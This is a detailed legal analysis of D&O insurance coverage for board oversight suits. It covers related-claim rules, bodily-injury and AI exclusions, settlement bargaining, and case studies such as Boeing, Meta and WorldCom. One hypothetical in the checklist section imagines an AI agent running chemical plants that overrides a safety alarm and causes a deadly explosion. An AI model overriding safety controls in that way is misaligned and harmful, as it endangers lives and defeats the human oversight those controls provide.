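Large disasters usually follow smaller incidents. If the company reported one of those incidents to its insurers, the insurers may argue that a later lawsuit belongs to the earlier policy year. Policies often treat claims as related if they share almost any fact, event or decision. If the lawsuit is related to the earlier incident, the new policy excludes it, and the old policy pays only if the earlier notice triggers its coverage and its limit has not been used up.

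The leading Delaware case involved Alexion, a drug company with $85 million of cover in one period and $105 million in the next. During the first period, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) demanded documents about Alexion's sales tactics, and the company told its insurers, according to Mondaq. Investors later brought a securities class action. In February 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court held that their suit had a "meaningful linkage" to the conduct in the earlier notice (The D&O Diary, 2025). Alexion therefore had to claim under the earlier $85 million programme.

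The law firm Barnes & Thornburg calls this a broad view of what is related, since the SEC and the investors had different legal theories and wanted different remedies. Oversight claims are easy to link to earlier events because plaintiffs often point to earlier accidents as warnings that the board ignored. Insurers can then argue that the claim began with those accidents.

Courts still look at how the policy treats related claims. In *Big V*, an investor sued in January 2024 to inspect the records of two private companies. The companies did not report the case to their insurer and renewed their policy in March. In May, the same investor brought a derivative suit over the same suspected misuse of money. The insurer refused to pay because the dispute had started before the renewal.

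The Delaware Superior Court agreed that the two cases were related but still found cover, because the exclusion applied only to matters reported under an earlier policy and nobody had reported the first case. Shareholders often demand company records before bringing an oversight claim, so boards will see this sequence again. It would still be a mistake to leave a case unreported on purpose, because other policies are worded differently. The court distinguished another Delaware case in which the policy expressly excluded any claim deemed to have started before the policy did.

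An early notice can also help directors. In its Alexion opinion, the Delaware Supreme Court described a "notice of circumstances" as a benefit to the insured (excerpted in Borel, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court, In re Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc. Insurance Appeals*). The company reports an event that may lead to a claim, and the current policy covers that claim if it comes later. This is especially useful when the insurer plans to add an exclusion at renewal. The notice needs enough detail to connect the event with the eventual lawsuit, and the claim draws on the limit for the year of the notice.

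### Bodily injury

Directors' insurers usually use a bodily-injury exclusion to leave injuries caused by a company's products to general liability insurance, the policy a business buys for injury and damage to outsiders. The exclusion's opening words determine whether it also removes cover for an oversight claim brought after people have died.

An exclusion of any claim "for" bodily injury removes coverage for lawsuits by victims and their families. Shareholders in an oversight case seek compensation for the company's financial loss, so their claim should still be covered. An exclusion of any claim "based upon or arising out of" bodily injury is much wider and could exclude the shareholders' claim too, because they would probably not have sued if nobody had been hurt.

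*Absolute Exclusions Are, Well…Absolute* (2026), published by PLUS, an association for liability insurance professionals, gives the example of a scaffolding collapse that injures five people. Shareholders then sue the construction company's directors for mismanagement. The insurer can consider the claim if the exclusion uses the "for" wording, but it pays neither a settlement nor defence costs if the wording is "arising out of".

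Court decisions support that warning. In 2009 a federal court in Kentucky held that whether a similar exclusion in a directors' policy applied depended on the underlying facts, not on the legal theory or what the insured people had done (*Underlying Facts, Not Claims Alleged or Actions of Insureds, Determine Applicability* (2009)). In 2024 a New York federal court ruled that a bodily injury exclusion barred a tour company's claim for cover after a bus crash killed three people and put thirty-two in hospital. Victims and relatives had accused the company of failing to supervise the bus operator (*Bodily Injury Exclusion in E&O Policy Bars Coverage Under New York Law*). That case involved professional liability insurance and suits by the victims, so an oversight claim is one step further removed from the injuries.

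Delaware courts prefer to read exclusions narrowly, but that may not protect directors from this wording. In a 2018 case about a different exclusion in a directors' policy, a Delaware judge read "arising out of" broadly and asked whether the claim would have existed but for the excluded conduct (The D&O Diary (2018)). A company can still argue that part of its loss came from fines, recalls or lost customers, but that argument is difficult if the deaths caused those too.

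The Blue Bell ice cream case shows why directors should not expect the company's general liability insurer to pay instead. Three years after shareholders sued over the listeria outbreak, the directors asked the company's general liability insurers to fund their defence. The policy covered damages "because of" bodily injury caused by an accident. In *Discover Property & Casualty Insurance Company v. Blue Bell Creameries USA* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the shareholders wanted compensation for financial loss, not for anyone's illness. It also held that knowingly ignoring contamination was not an accident under Texas law.

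Together, these readings could leave directors with no cover from either policy. The general liability insurer can refuse because the suit is not about bodily injury in the required sense, and the directors' insurer can refuse because the suit arose from bodily injury. But the Fifth Circuit's reasoning helps directors whose exclusion uses the word "for", because it treats the shareholders' claim as separate from the victims' injuries.

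Directors of AI companies should also check what counts as an injury under their policy. The D&O Diary (2016) quotes a policy exclusion that listed mental anguish, humiliation and emotional distress along with physical harm. An exclusion like that could apply to a claim over harm caused by a chatbot, even if nobody was physically injured.

Companies can negotiate exceptions, which insurers call carve-backs. Sharkey and Newell, writing for the broker Gallagher in 2026, recommend one for securities claims and another for losses that the company cannot indemnify. The second applies to settlements of Delaware derivative suits. It might not apply to defence costs, because the company can pay those, so the company could have to bear them itself. An exception for securities claims alone may not be enough, because the policy's definition of such claims may not include derivative suits. Sharkey and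 Newell add that well-negotiated Side A difference-in-conditions policies usually have no bodily-injury exclusion.

### AI exclusions in directors' policies

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' policies and some other lines. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, lists four kinds of claim that it removes:

- claims arising from the use, deployment or development of AI
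- claims about a company's statements concerning AI
- claims that a company broke laws on AI
- claims arising from a demand or legal requirement to investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks

An oversight claim against the board of an AI developer would probably fall under the development heading, and perhaps under the last one too. The exclusion uses "arising out of" wording, so a claim could trigger it even if the plaintiff's legal theory never mentions AI.

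The definition of AI is also very wide, covering machine-based systems that make inferences in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) raises the question of whether definitions in such exclusions cover chatbots, client portals and software that completes documents, and suggests that the policyholder, or even the insurer, may not always know.

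The exclusion removes one kind of risk from an ordinary company's cover, but it could remove nearly all the cover for a company whose only business is developing AI. The directors could argue that this makes the cover illusory, a result that Delaware courts try to avoid when interpreting a policy. But the wording is fairly clear, and an insurer could answer that the company knew what it was buying. The company would do far better to refuse the exclusion than to rely on the directors' argument later.

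It is unclear how many directors' policies contain an AI exclusion. Rough Notes, a trade magazine, names AIG, Berkley, Chubb, Great American and QBE as insurers that have developed restrictions on AI claims, but they may not use these restrictions widely, and some may be for other types of insurance. *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", says sweeping exclusions are beginning to appear in directors' policies. In April 2026, however, PropertyCasualty360 still described AI-related suits as falling within standard directors' cover. Together, these sources suggest that most policies do not yet exclude AI, but that a company that builds it should expect its insurers to ask for an exclusion.

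### AI exclusions in general liability policies

Exclusions are more standardised in general liability insurance. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose forms most general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), its definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code. ISO also wrote a version limited to injuries such as defamation and another for products and completed work.

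In August, a coverage lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, and expected adoption to follow soon. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described AI exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability policies. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' wordings still did not mention AI. None of these reports gives the share of policies with an exclusion.

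An ISO exclusion in the company's general liability policy does not remove its directors' insurance, but it can still hurt the directors indirectly. If an AI accident kills people and the company has to compensate the families without insurance, it may run out of money and be unable to pay the directors' legal costs.

No court appears to have ruled yet on either Berkley's exclusion or the ISO forms. Lyons expects disputes over how far they reach. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that there had been very few AI claims so far (quoted by Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that, for many familiar risks, nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. If he is right, an exclusion for anything "arising out of" AI could exclude much more than the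 buyer expects. Marsh earns its money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in resisting exclusions, but Studer's point about causes is a good one.

### A checklist for an oversight claim after an AI accident

In a hypothetical case, a Delaware company based in San Francisco has an AI agent that runs chemical plants. In 2026 the agent causes a leak that hurts nobody. The company gives its insurers detailed notice of the leak and of possible claims that the board failed to supervise the agent. When the company renews its insurance for 2027, the insurers add an AI exclusion to every policy. A few months later the agent overrides an alarm at another plant, and an explosion kills 30 people. Shareholders, including one who left the company's board a year earlier, bring an oversight claim.

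The 2026 programme has $250 million of shared cover and a separate $50 million Side A policy, and nobody else has claimed on it. The shared policies exclude claims arising out of bodily injury, except for losses that the company cannot indemnify.

| Question | Answer for these directors |
|---|---|
| Has a court made a final finding of deliberate misconduct against this director in this case? | No. The conduct exclusion does not apply to a settlement before trial. |
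| Which state's law governs the policy? | Probably Delaware's if a Delaware court decides. In California, the insurers could try to use section 533. |
| Is an insured person suing or helping the plaintiffs? | Yes, the former director. The exception for derivative suits may fail while that person remains a plaintiff. |
| Is the claim related to something the company has already reported? | Probably. Both accidents involve the same agent and the same alleged failure of oversight, so the 2026 policies apply. |
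| Does the policy exclude claims "for" bodily injury, or any claim "arising out of" it? | Any claim arising out of it, but the exception restores cover for the settlement. The company may have to pay the defence costs. |
| Does the policy for the right year exclude AI? | No. The insurers added that exclusion in 2027. |

If the former director drops out and Delaware law applies, the directors have up to $300 million for a settlement. Without the exception in the bodily-injury clause, they could lose the shared cover and have only the $50 million Side A policy, assuming it has no such exclusion. If a court decided the explosion was unrelated to the leak, the 2027 policies would apply instead. An AI exclusion as broad as Berkley's could then leave the directors with no insurance.

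## How oversight suits settle, and for how much

If no exclusion applies, the parties to an oversight suit usually bargain over how much of the insurers' money the company will receive. Insurers paid the full $237.5 million settlement in the suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 Max crashes, and the full $190 million settlement in the suit against Meta's leaders over users' privacy. Boeing had lost more than $20 billion, and Meta's shareholders were claiming at least $7 billion.

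### Why each side wants the insurers to pay

The Boeing plaintiffs tried to get as much of the company's directors' insurance as they could, and Joel Friedlander, one of their lawyers, explained why in unusual detail at the approval hearing (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). Boeing had $550 million of this insurance, more than the directors most likely to be liable could have paid themselves. Those directors also had to agree to any deal. They had insurance for this kind of suit, and Friedlander thought that demanding even a symbolic sum from one of them would have ruled out a settlement funded by insurers.

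Delay would have left less insurance money to recover. Friedlander had no doubt that, without a deal, Boeing's board would soon appoint a special litigation committee, a group of independent directors who can take over a derivative claim and decide whether to pursue, settle or drop it. The lawsuit would have stopped while the committee investigated, and the insurance could have paid for both the committee and the defence. A securities class action against Boeing might have used up more of the insurance. The committee could also have settled for less than the plaintiffs negotiated.

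Plaintiffs' lawyers have their own reason to avoid a trial, since they usually earn a share of the recovery and nothing if they lose. In the Boeing case, they received $18.3 million, or 7.69% of the settlement. At that rate, recovering another $100 million for the company would have earned them about $7.7 million more, while losing at trial would have cost them the entire fee.

For directors, a settlement removes the risk of a judgment that neither the company nor the insurers will pay. It also usually spares them from testifying in public. As long as the amount stays within the insurance limits, they have little financial reason to care whether it is $150 million or $250 million.

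The company receives the settlement money, less the plaintiffs' legal fees. It also avoids more years of litigation over its own failures, which can further damage its reputation.

### How an offer within the limits presses an insurer

Insurers have the strongest reason to haggle because they pay the settlement. Suppose $300 million of cover remains, and plaintiffs with a 40% chance of winning $1 billion at trial offer to settle for $200 million. If the insurers refuse, the most they can lose under the policy is $300 million, so their expected payment is $120 million plus defence costs up to the limit. They might well prefer a trial, but the directors would then face a 40% chance of owing $700 million between them.

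Courts in many American states deal with this conflict by penalising insurers that unreasonably refuse a settlement within the policy limits. Such an insurer may have to pay the whole judgment, including the part above its limit. In the example, that would raise the insurers' expected cost of refusing from $120 million to $400 million, making a $200 million settlement cheaper than refusing. This gives plaintiffs' lawyers good reason to make an offer within the remaining cover and to set a deadline for accepting it.

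The rule is strongest when the insurer controls the defence, as a car insurer normally does. Directors usually choose their own lawyers, and the typical policy requires the insurer's consent to a settlement, which the insurer cannot unreasonably withhold. Directors who want to accept an offer should therefore ask for consent in writing and explain how large a judgment could be, so that they have a record to use if the insurer refuses and they lose the case.

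The conduct exclusion gives insurers bargaining power. If the insurers think they would have an even chance of avoiding payment after a trial loss, their expected payment in the example falls from $120 million to $60 million. But the exclusion is narrow enough that they might have to pay anyway. The threat of invoking it is more likely to lower the settlement amount than to prevent a settlement, because both the plaintiffs and the directors would be worse off without the insurance.

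A tower slows the bargaining. An insurer whose layer covers losses between $150 million and $200 million pays nothing if the case settles for $150 million, but its full $50 million if it settles at $200 million. It will resist that increase much harder than the insurers below it, which owe their full limits at either price. Friedlander said that in the Boeing talks, the defendants and every insurer in the programme had to agree to each change in price.

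### What the judge checks

A judge must approve the settlement of a derivative suit after shareholders have had notice and a chance to object. The plaintiffs are settling a claim that belongs to the company, and most shareholders have no part in the negotiations. Without court review, defendants might buy off the plaintiffs' lawyers with a generous fee and give the company very little.

In the Boeing case, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn described her task as weighing the "give" against the "get". The company gives up its claims, which are worth less than the damages alleged because they might fail. In return, it gets money and any reforms. The judge considers the strength of the claims and the likely defences, then applies her own business judgment. The settlement passes if it falls within the range that a reasonable plaintiff could accept, knowing what was known at the time and under no compulsion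 to settle. It can pass even if the plaintiffs could have done slightly better.

This test gives a judge little reason to insist that directors pay personally. A dollar from an insurer is worth as much to the company as a dollar from a director, and is easier to collect. Zurn said it was not clear that she could reject an otherwise reasonable settlement for failing to extract "contrition or confession". She was checking whether the plaintiffs had represented the company loyally and competently, which they can do without making the directors pay anything.

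### Boeing: $237.5 million

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off the coast of Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. In both cases, the 737 Max's new flight control software, MCAS, had forced the plane down. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not explained it adequately to pilots or regulators. American regulators then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation.

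New York State's pension fund and a Colorado pension fund for firefighters and police led the oversight suit. They obtained about 44,100 company documents, totaling more than 630,000 pages. They alleged that the board had no system for receiving reports on aircraft safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash.

On 7 September 2021, Zurn refused to dismiss the main claim against the directors because the facts alleged, if true, supported an inference that they had known their oversight was inadequate. She dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the plaintiffs had not shown that asking the board to pursue it would have been futile. Zurn later emphasised that she had not found anybody liable. The ruling still put the directors at real risk of a trial, and the parties agreed in principle to settle on 6 October.

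Insurers agreed to pay the entire $237.5 million Boeing settlement. Under the agreement, as quoted by The D&O Diary, nobody else had "any obligation to pay the Monetary Settlement Amount, in whole or in part". The settlement therefore gave Boeing no right to collect from the directors if an insurer failed to pay. The directors denied wrongdoing and said they were settling because of the expense, uncertainty and risks of litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021).

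The agreement capped the plaintiffs' legal fees at 12.5% of the settlement, or about $29.7 million. The lawyers asked for less, and the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022) awarded them $18.26 million, including expenses. That left about $219 million for Boeing.

Boeing also agreed to several safety reforms. It would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety and keep at least three such directors on the board. Its chief aerospace safety officer would report to the full board at least twice a year. A new ombudsperson would hear confidential concerns from employees, including staff who did safety work on behalf of the aviation regulator. The ombudsperson programme had to last five years and the other measures at least four.

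Friedlander said the reforms had become a priority partly because the insurance in practice capped the settlement money. Some of the reforms changed little. For example, Boeing agreed that its bylaws would require separate people as chair and chief executive, but different people already held the two posts.

The settlement equalled roughly 1.2% of Boeing's $20 billion loss, or 1.1% if the loss includes its litigation costs. Even if the insurers had paid all $550 million, Boeing would have recovered only 2.4% of that larger loss.

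These percentages compare the settlement with the harm to the company, not with the damages the plaintiffs could have proved. Friedlander thought it would be very hard to show that better oversight would have prevented the design flaw before the first crash. His stronger argument was that the directors should have acted between the two crashes. But grounding and repairing the aircraft then would still have cost Boeing a huge amount, so the directors' failure could account only for the added harm, such as the second crash and perhaps a longer grounding. Friedlander expected damages on that theory to be far below $20 billion, though probably still above the available insurance.

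Two of the more than 96,000 shareholders who received paper notices objected to the settlement. One, Walter Ryan, owned about $6 million of shares. Boeing disclosed the size of its insurance after he asked. Ryan's lawyer complained that the plaintiffs had obtained only 43% of the insurance cover and about 1% of the losses, none of it from the directors. He pointed out that Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had left with $62 million. He argued that a contribution of about $1 million from Muilenburg would have sent a different signal and deterred future failures.

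The complaint about the 43% is weaker than it sounds. If a win at trial would have brought in all $550 million of insurance and nothing else, going to trial would have been worth more on average than settling only if the plaintiffs had a better than 43% chance of winning. Adding all of Muilenburg's $62 million lowers that threshold to 39%. Both calculations overstate the value of going to trial because they ignore delay, further defence costs and the possibility that insurers would contest cover after a finding of bad faith.

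Ryan's lawyer had a better point about deterrence. A million dollars in personal payments would have made almost no difference to Boeing's recovery, but it would have shown other directors that they could lose their own money. But the plaintiffs represented Boeing and had no duty to deter directors elsewhere. They argued that insisting on personal payments would have reduced the total. Zurn approved the settlement and gave priority to the money and reforms.

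Boeing's insurers also paid in a smaller derivative case. Cohen Milstein (2022) reports a $6.25 million settlement of litigation over a company bylaw that required certain shareholder suits to be filed in Delaware.

### Meta: $190 million

Insurers paid the whole settlement at Meta, even though its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is one of the richest people in the world. The Meta plaintiffs could not say, as the Boeing plaintiffs could, that insurance was the largest source of money available.

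Shareholders began suing in April 2018, soon after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had secretly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. They claimed that the leaders of Facebook (now Meta) had failed to make the company comply with a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over alleged breaches of that order.

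The plaintiffs also made claims beyond oversight, alleging that directors had overpaid in the FTC deal to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, and that he had traded shares on inside information. The defendants denied all the allegations. Reuters' *Meta investors, Zuckerberg reach settlement to end trial over Facebook privacy litigation* (2025) puts the total claim at $8 billion, while Insurance Journal puts it at no less than $7 billion.

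In May 2023 the court refused to dismiss the breach-of-duty claims. The plaintiffs then obtained more than 1.7 million documents and questioned over two dozen witnesses. Four full-day mediations failed between November 2024 and June 2025, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025). The mediator was Layn Phillips, the former federal judge who had also handled the Boeing talks.

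The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and was due to last eight days. The next morning, the parties accepted a proposal from the mediator, and the judge stopped the trial, so Zuckerberg and Meta's former chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, no longer had to testify as scheduled. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes the case as the first Caremark suit to reach trial, so no trial judgment yet shows how a court would calculate damages.

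The parties kept the amount secret until November. Hals, reporting for Reuters, confirmed that the $190 million came from directors' insurance and that the plaintiffs' lawyers would seek up to 30% of it in fees, plus $4.8 million in expenses. If the court awarded the maximum, Meta would keep about $128 million. The court approved the settlement on 7 April 2026.

Meta also agreed to change some of its rules. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) lists quarterly reports on privacy problems to a board committee and a separate code of conduct for directors. Zuckerberg lost his power to decide whether directors had conflicts of interest. Executives would need approval from Meta's chief legal officer before selling shares under pre-arranged trading plans.

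The settlement came to between 2.4% and 2.7% of the amount claimed. In Boeing's case, the defendants' limited wealth helps explain such a low ratio, but Zuckerberg could have paid a judgment of several billion dollars. If the plaintiffs had believed they had even a 10% chance of winning $7 billion from him, the claim would have been worth $700 million on average.

The Facebook plaintiffs may have settled because they thought their chance of winning anything close to $7 billion was tiny. They would have had to show that each defendant acted in bad faith and that this caused the fines and legal costs. The defendants planned to argue that Facebook had strong privacy controls and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived it. Even if the court had found the defendants liable, it might have awarded much less.

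The lawyers' incentives probably mattered too. They had worked on the case for years and could ask for up to $57 million in fees if it settled, but would get nothing if they lost. The pension funds that led the case also had reason to prefer a certain $190 million to a verdict that the defendants would surely appeal. The outcome shows that plaintiffs may not insist on personal payment even when a defendant can afford it, though it does not show how much each of these reasons mattered.

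### Other large settlements and who paid them

The D&O Diary keeps an unofficial list of the largest derivative settlements. Many of the entries concern mergers, executive pay or other conflicts of interest. The largest, Tesla's $735 million settlement, was over directors' pay, and the directors themselves had to give up money and stock options. The table covers large settlements over alleged oversight failures, though some of these suits included other claims.

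| Company | Subject of the suit | Cash settlement ($ million) | Year agreed | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Fake customer accounts | 240 | 2019 | Insurers |
| Boeing | 737 Max crashes | 237.5 | 2021 | Insurers |
| Meta | Users' privacy | 190 | 2025 | Insurers |
| FirstEnergy | Bribery | 180 | 2022 | Insurers |
| McKesson | Opioids | 175 | 2020 | Insurers |
| Cardinal Health | Opioids | 124 | 2022 | Not confirmed |
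| Walmart | Opioids | 123 | 2024 | Not confirmed |

According to separate posts on The D&O Diary, insurers paid the Wells Fargo, FirstEnergy and McKesson settlements. The list gives only amounts, so it does not show who paid for Cardinal Health or Walmart. Delaware law barred Walmart from paying for its directors, which leaves insurers or the individuals themselves as the possible payers. The Blue Bell ice cream case is not on the list, whose smallest entry is $62.5 million.

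Wells Fargo's settlement is sometimes quoted as $320 million, but $80 million of that was the parties' estimate of the value of non-cash benefits. Comparisons of settlements should exclude such estimates, because neither the directors nor their insurers paid those amounts to the company.

The same problem is much larger at Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2025 it settled a derivative suit over its antitrust troubles by promising to spend $500 million over ten years on rebuilding its compliance system. The settlement ranks second on The D&O Diary's list, above every settlement in the table, but Alphabet itself will provide the money. Delaware's ban on indemnifying derivative settlements does not prevent this, because the company is paying for its own reforms.

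Alphabet had made a similar promise in 2020, when it settled a suit over sexual harassment by committing $310 million over ten years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock approved the settlement but did not accept the $310 million as a measure of its benefit. "It's a cost from the company," he said, though he thought the spending might prove a wonderful investment. Better compliance may well save Alphabet more than it costs, but a director can't use the $500 million to estimate personal exposure or decide how much insurance to buy.

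### How often derivative settlements include money

Most derivative settlements are far smaller than those in the table. *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes*, a report by Bulan, Davis and Hingorani (2026) for the consultancy Cornerstone Research, covers derivative suits that ran alongside securities class actions with the same or similar allegations. They started with 624 class actions that settled between 2019 and mid-2026, found that 301 had accompanying derivative suits, and identified settlements in 164 of those suits.

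Only 39 of the 164 settlements, or 24%, included money beyond the plaintiffs' legal fees. The other 125 brought the company no cash, although nearly all included governance reforms. The median among the 39 was $9.2 million. A quarter were for $2.6 million or less, and a quarter for $20.8 million or more. Boeing's settlement was about 26 times the median.

The 24% is a share of settlements, so it overstates the chance that a newly filed suit will bring in money. The remaining 137 derivative suits included dismissed cases, pending cases and some whose outcome the researchers could not determine. If none of those produced money, only 13% of all 301 suits would have done so.

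The D&O Diary describes large cash settlements as a regular feature of derivative litigation, although most such suits once ended with only reforms and legal fees. That is true of the biggest cases, but the typical case seems to have changed much less. Bulan and colleagues cite an earlier study of suits connected with class actions filed between 2005 and 2008, in which 21% of settlements included money. The two samples are not identical, but the small difference between their results suggests that cash is still the exception.

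Derivative settlements that included cash tended to come in more serious cases. The median settlement in the related class action was $38.2 million when the derivative settlement included cash and $12.2 million when it did not. The Securities and Exchange Commission had also taken action in about 26% of the cases with cash, compared with 14% of those without. The median cash settlement was $13.1 million in the Delaware Court of Chancery and $7.5 million elsewhere. However, only about one in eight of the 164 settlements came from that court.

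These figures describe suits that accompanied securities class actions, a different group from oversight suits. Many of the derivative plaintiffs complained mainly that the company had misled investors. The sample also leaves out any oversight suit without a related class action that had already settled. The 24% is therefore a reasonable starting point for an ordinary derivative suit filed after a fall in the share price. It is probably too low for an oversight claim that has survived a motion to dismiss after a disaster, because a judge has then found that the alleged facts could support liability. For such a claim, the cases in the table are a better guide to how large a settlement could be, but they are the largest settlements and don't show what is typical.

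In an ordinary suit, the derivative settlement alone is unlikely to exceed the insurance. Even a $20.8 million settlement would fit within the median programme in the Baldwin Group's survey and leave money for defence costs. The bigger risk to a director is the related class action, which could use up the shared cover first.

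## When directors have paid from their own pockets

Most known cases in which outside directors (directors who are not company executives) have paid with their own money were securities class actions, not derivative suits. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner looked for every such payment at American public companies from 1980 through 2005. They found 13 cases, and none was a Caremark claim.

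### How the study counted payments

Court records rarely show who funded a settlement, and the parties sometimes keep it vague on purpose. Black and colleagues searched case law, news reports and regulators' releases, then conducted telephone interviews with senior lawyers at 24 firms that represent plaintiffs and 67 that mainly represent defendants or insurers, as well as executives at eight insurers and seven brokers. Quite often one person remembered outside directors paying, but another explained that an insurer had covered the payment or that the "outside" director was really an executive.

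The study counted damages, settlements and legal costs that nobody reimbursed. It left out insider trading and cases where a major shareholder paid for its own representative on the board.

Thirteen is very few compared with the number of suits filed. Investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone, and 1,754 had settled by the end of 2004. Directors greatly overestimate the risk. *Outside Directors' Liability*, a shorter 2005 article on the same research, reports that the outside directors surveyed thought about 5% of shareholder suits led to a personal payment. At that rate, those securities suits alone would have led to about 160 payments.

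Ten of the 13 cases involved what Black and colleagues call oversight failure, a term they use broadly. Eight of the ten were securities cases, one was a suit by creditors of a bankrupt company, and one concerned the sale of a company. The other three of the 13 involved conflicts of interest or the directors' own pay.

Only one payment followed a trial, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. The researchers found 37 securities cases that went to judgment, and outside directors were still defendants in only eight when the trial began. They also found 17 trials in which shareholders sought damages from outside directors for breach of duty. The plaintiffs won six, including *Van Gorkom*.

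### Van Gorkom: the buyer paid most of the bill

In *Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, who had agreed to sell the company without informing themselves properly. The parties then settled for $23.5 million, but Trans Union had only $10 million of directors' insurance, leaving $13.5 million uninsured.

The Pritzker family, which controlled the buyer, paid the part of the settlement that insurance didn't cover. In return, the family asked the directors to give a tenth of that amount, $1.35 million, to charity, or $135,000 each. Jerome Van Gorkom, Trans Union's chief executive, made the donations for several directors who would have struggled to afford them. So the plaintiffs received nothing from the outside directors, and some of those directors may not have paid anything.

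The insurance was too small, but Trans Union should have been able to indemnify the directors. Delaware law allowed this for directors who had acted in good faith, because the shareholders were suing for their own losses, and the company had almost certainly promised to do it. Black and colleagues suggest that the buyer may have disputed that promise, and that the donations were a compromise.

Delaware's legislators responded to the case by allowing exculpation clauses, which would now defeat most claims of this kind.

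### WorldCom: $24.75 million from twelve directors

WorldCom, a telecommunications company, went bankrupt in 2002 after its executives overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Its twelve outside directors paid investors $24.75 million of their own money, on top of $35 million from insurers. (Some accounts give $18 million, the figure in an earlier agreement that collapsed.) The directors reportedly paid about 20% of their combined wealth, excluding their main homes, retirement accounts and some marital property.

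The average payment was about $2.1 million. According to *Outside Directors' Liability*, directors of the largest companies earned about $140,000 a year in fees at the time, so a director would have needed nearly 15 years on such a board to earn the amount of the average payment.

The WorldCom plaintiffs had a much easier case to prove than an oversight claim. The company had sold two of the largest bond issues in history during the fraud. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, directors are liable for false statements in the documents for such a sale unless they prove they took reasonable care. Two investigations found that WorldCom's directors had been very passive but had not known about the accounting fraud. Those findings would have made it very hard to prove bad faith in an oversight suit, but a section 11 plaintiff doesn't have to show that a director knew the statements were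 false. The same rule applies when a company sells shares to the public, as some AI developers may do.

The possible damages were also ruinous. The section 11 claim was for $11 billion. One of the investors' lawyers tried the case in front of four mock juries, which on average assigned the directors 20% of the responsibility. Their share would have been $2.2 billion if the investors had won the full amount.

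WorldCom had $85 million of insurance left, and its insurers were trying to cancel it, arguing that the company had lied when it applied for the policies. The policies had no severability clause, which would have protected innocent directors from a cancellation caused by someone else's lies. Such clauses were available by the time of the study, but companies had to negotiate for them in every layer of coverage.

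Alan Hevesi, who ran New York State's pension fund, led the suit and insisted on personal payments to send "a strong message" to other boards. This would probably have achieved little if WorldCom had been solvent. The lead investor in a class action has a duty to the whole class, and could not easily justify refusing a good offer from the company just to get the same money from its directors. At WorldCom, the demand probably cost the class little because the investment banks were holding up the settlement anyway.

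### Enron: $13 million from ten directors

Ten outside directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid investors $13 million. Enron's outside directors also paid $1.5 million to settle a suit by the US Department of Labor under the federal law that protects employees' pensions.

Enron had bought $350 million of directors' insurance, and by the time of the settlement its insurers were no longer disputing cover. But only $200 million was left, and litigation was using up another $6.5 million a month. Investors were claiming about $25 billion, including $1 billion under section 11. The insurance was far too small for these claims, though it would have been generous for almost any other company.

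The University of California's regents led the Enron case and, like Hevesi, insisted that directors contribute their own money. The directors' $13 million equalled 10% of what they had received from selling Enron shares while the fraud kept the price high. Enron is therefore a less clear example than WorldCom of directors paying for poor oversight, because they were partly giving up trading gains. The burden also seems to have been very uneven. One director had sold more than $100 million of shares, and according to *Outside Directors' Liability*, some paid nothing.

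### Directors who could not afford to win

At smaller companies, outside directors have paid because they had no insurance to cover their legal fees. Black and colleagues call this "can't afford to win". If defending a weak claim would cost a director $500,000, settling it for $150,000 is cheaper, even if the director expects to win.

Ramtek, a computer graphics company, had bought no directors' insurance, hoping this would make it a less attractive target. Baldwin-United sold this insurance to other companies but had none itself. At a company unnamed in the study, the directors got the suit dismissed early but recovered only part of their legal fees, because two insurers had refused to pay.

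The closest parallel to a modern Delaware oversight suit is Fuqua Industries, although it concerned a conflict of interest. Shareholders brought a derivative suit after the directors approved a deal with a related company. Fuqua was solvent and advanced the directors' legal costs, but it could not pay a derivative settlement for them. Its insurer, Reliance, had gone bankrupt, so some outside directors contributed to the settlement themselves, though reportedly little compared with what the executives paid.

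| Case | Kind of suit | What outside directors paid | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gorkom | Shareholders' own claim over a sale | Up to $1.35 million, to charity | Insurance too small, and the buyer may have disputed indemnification |
| WorldCom | Securities | $24.75 million | Company bankrupt, insurance tiny for the claim and contested |
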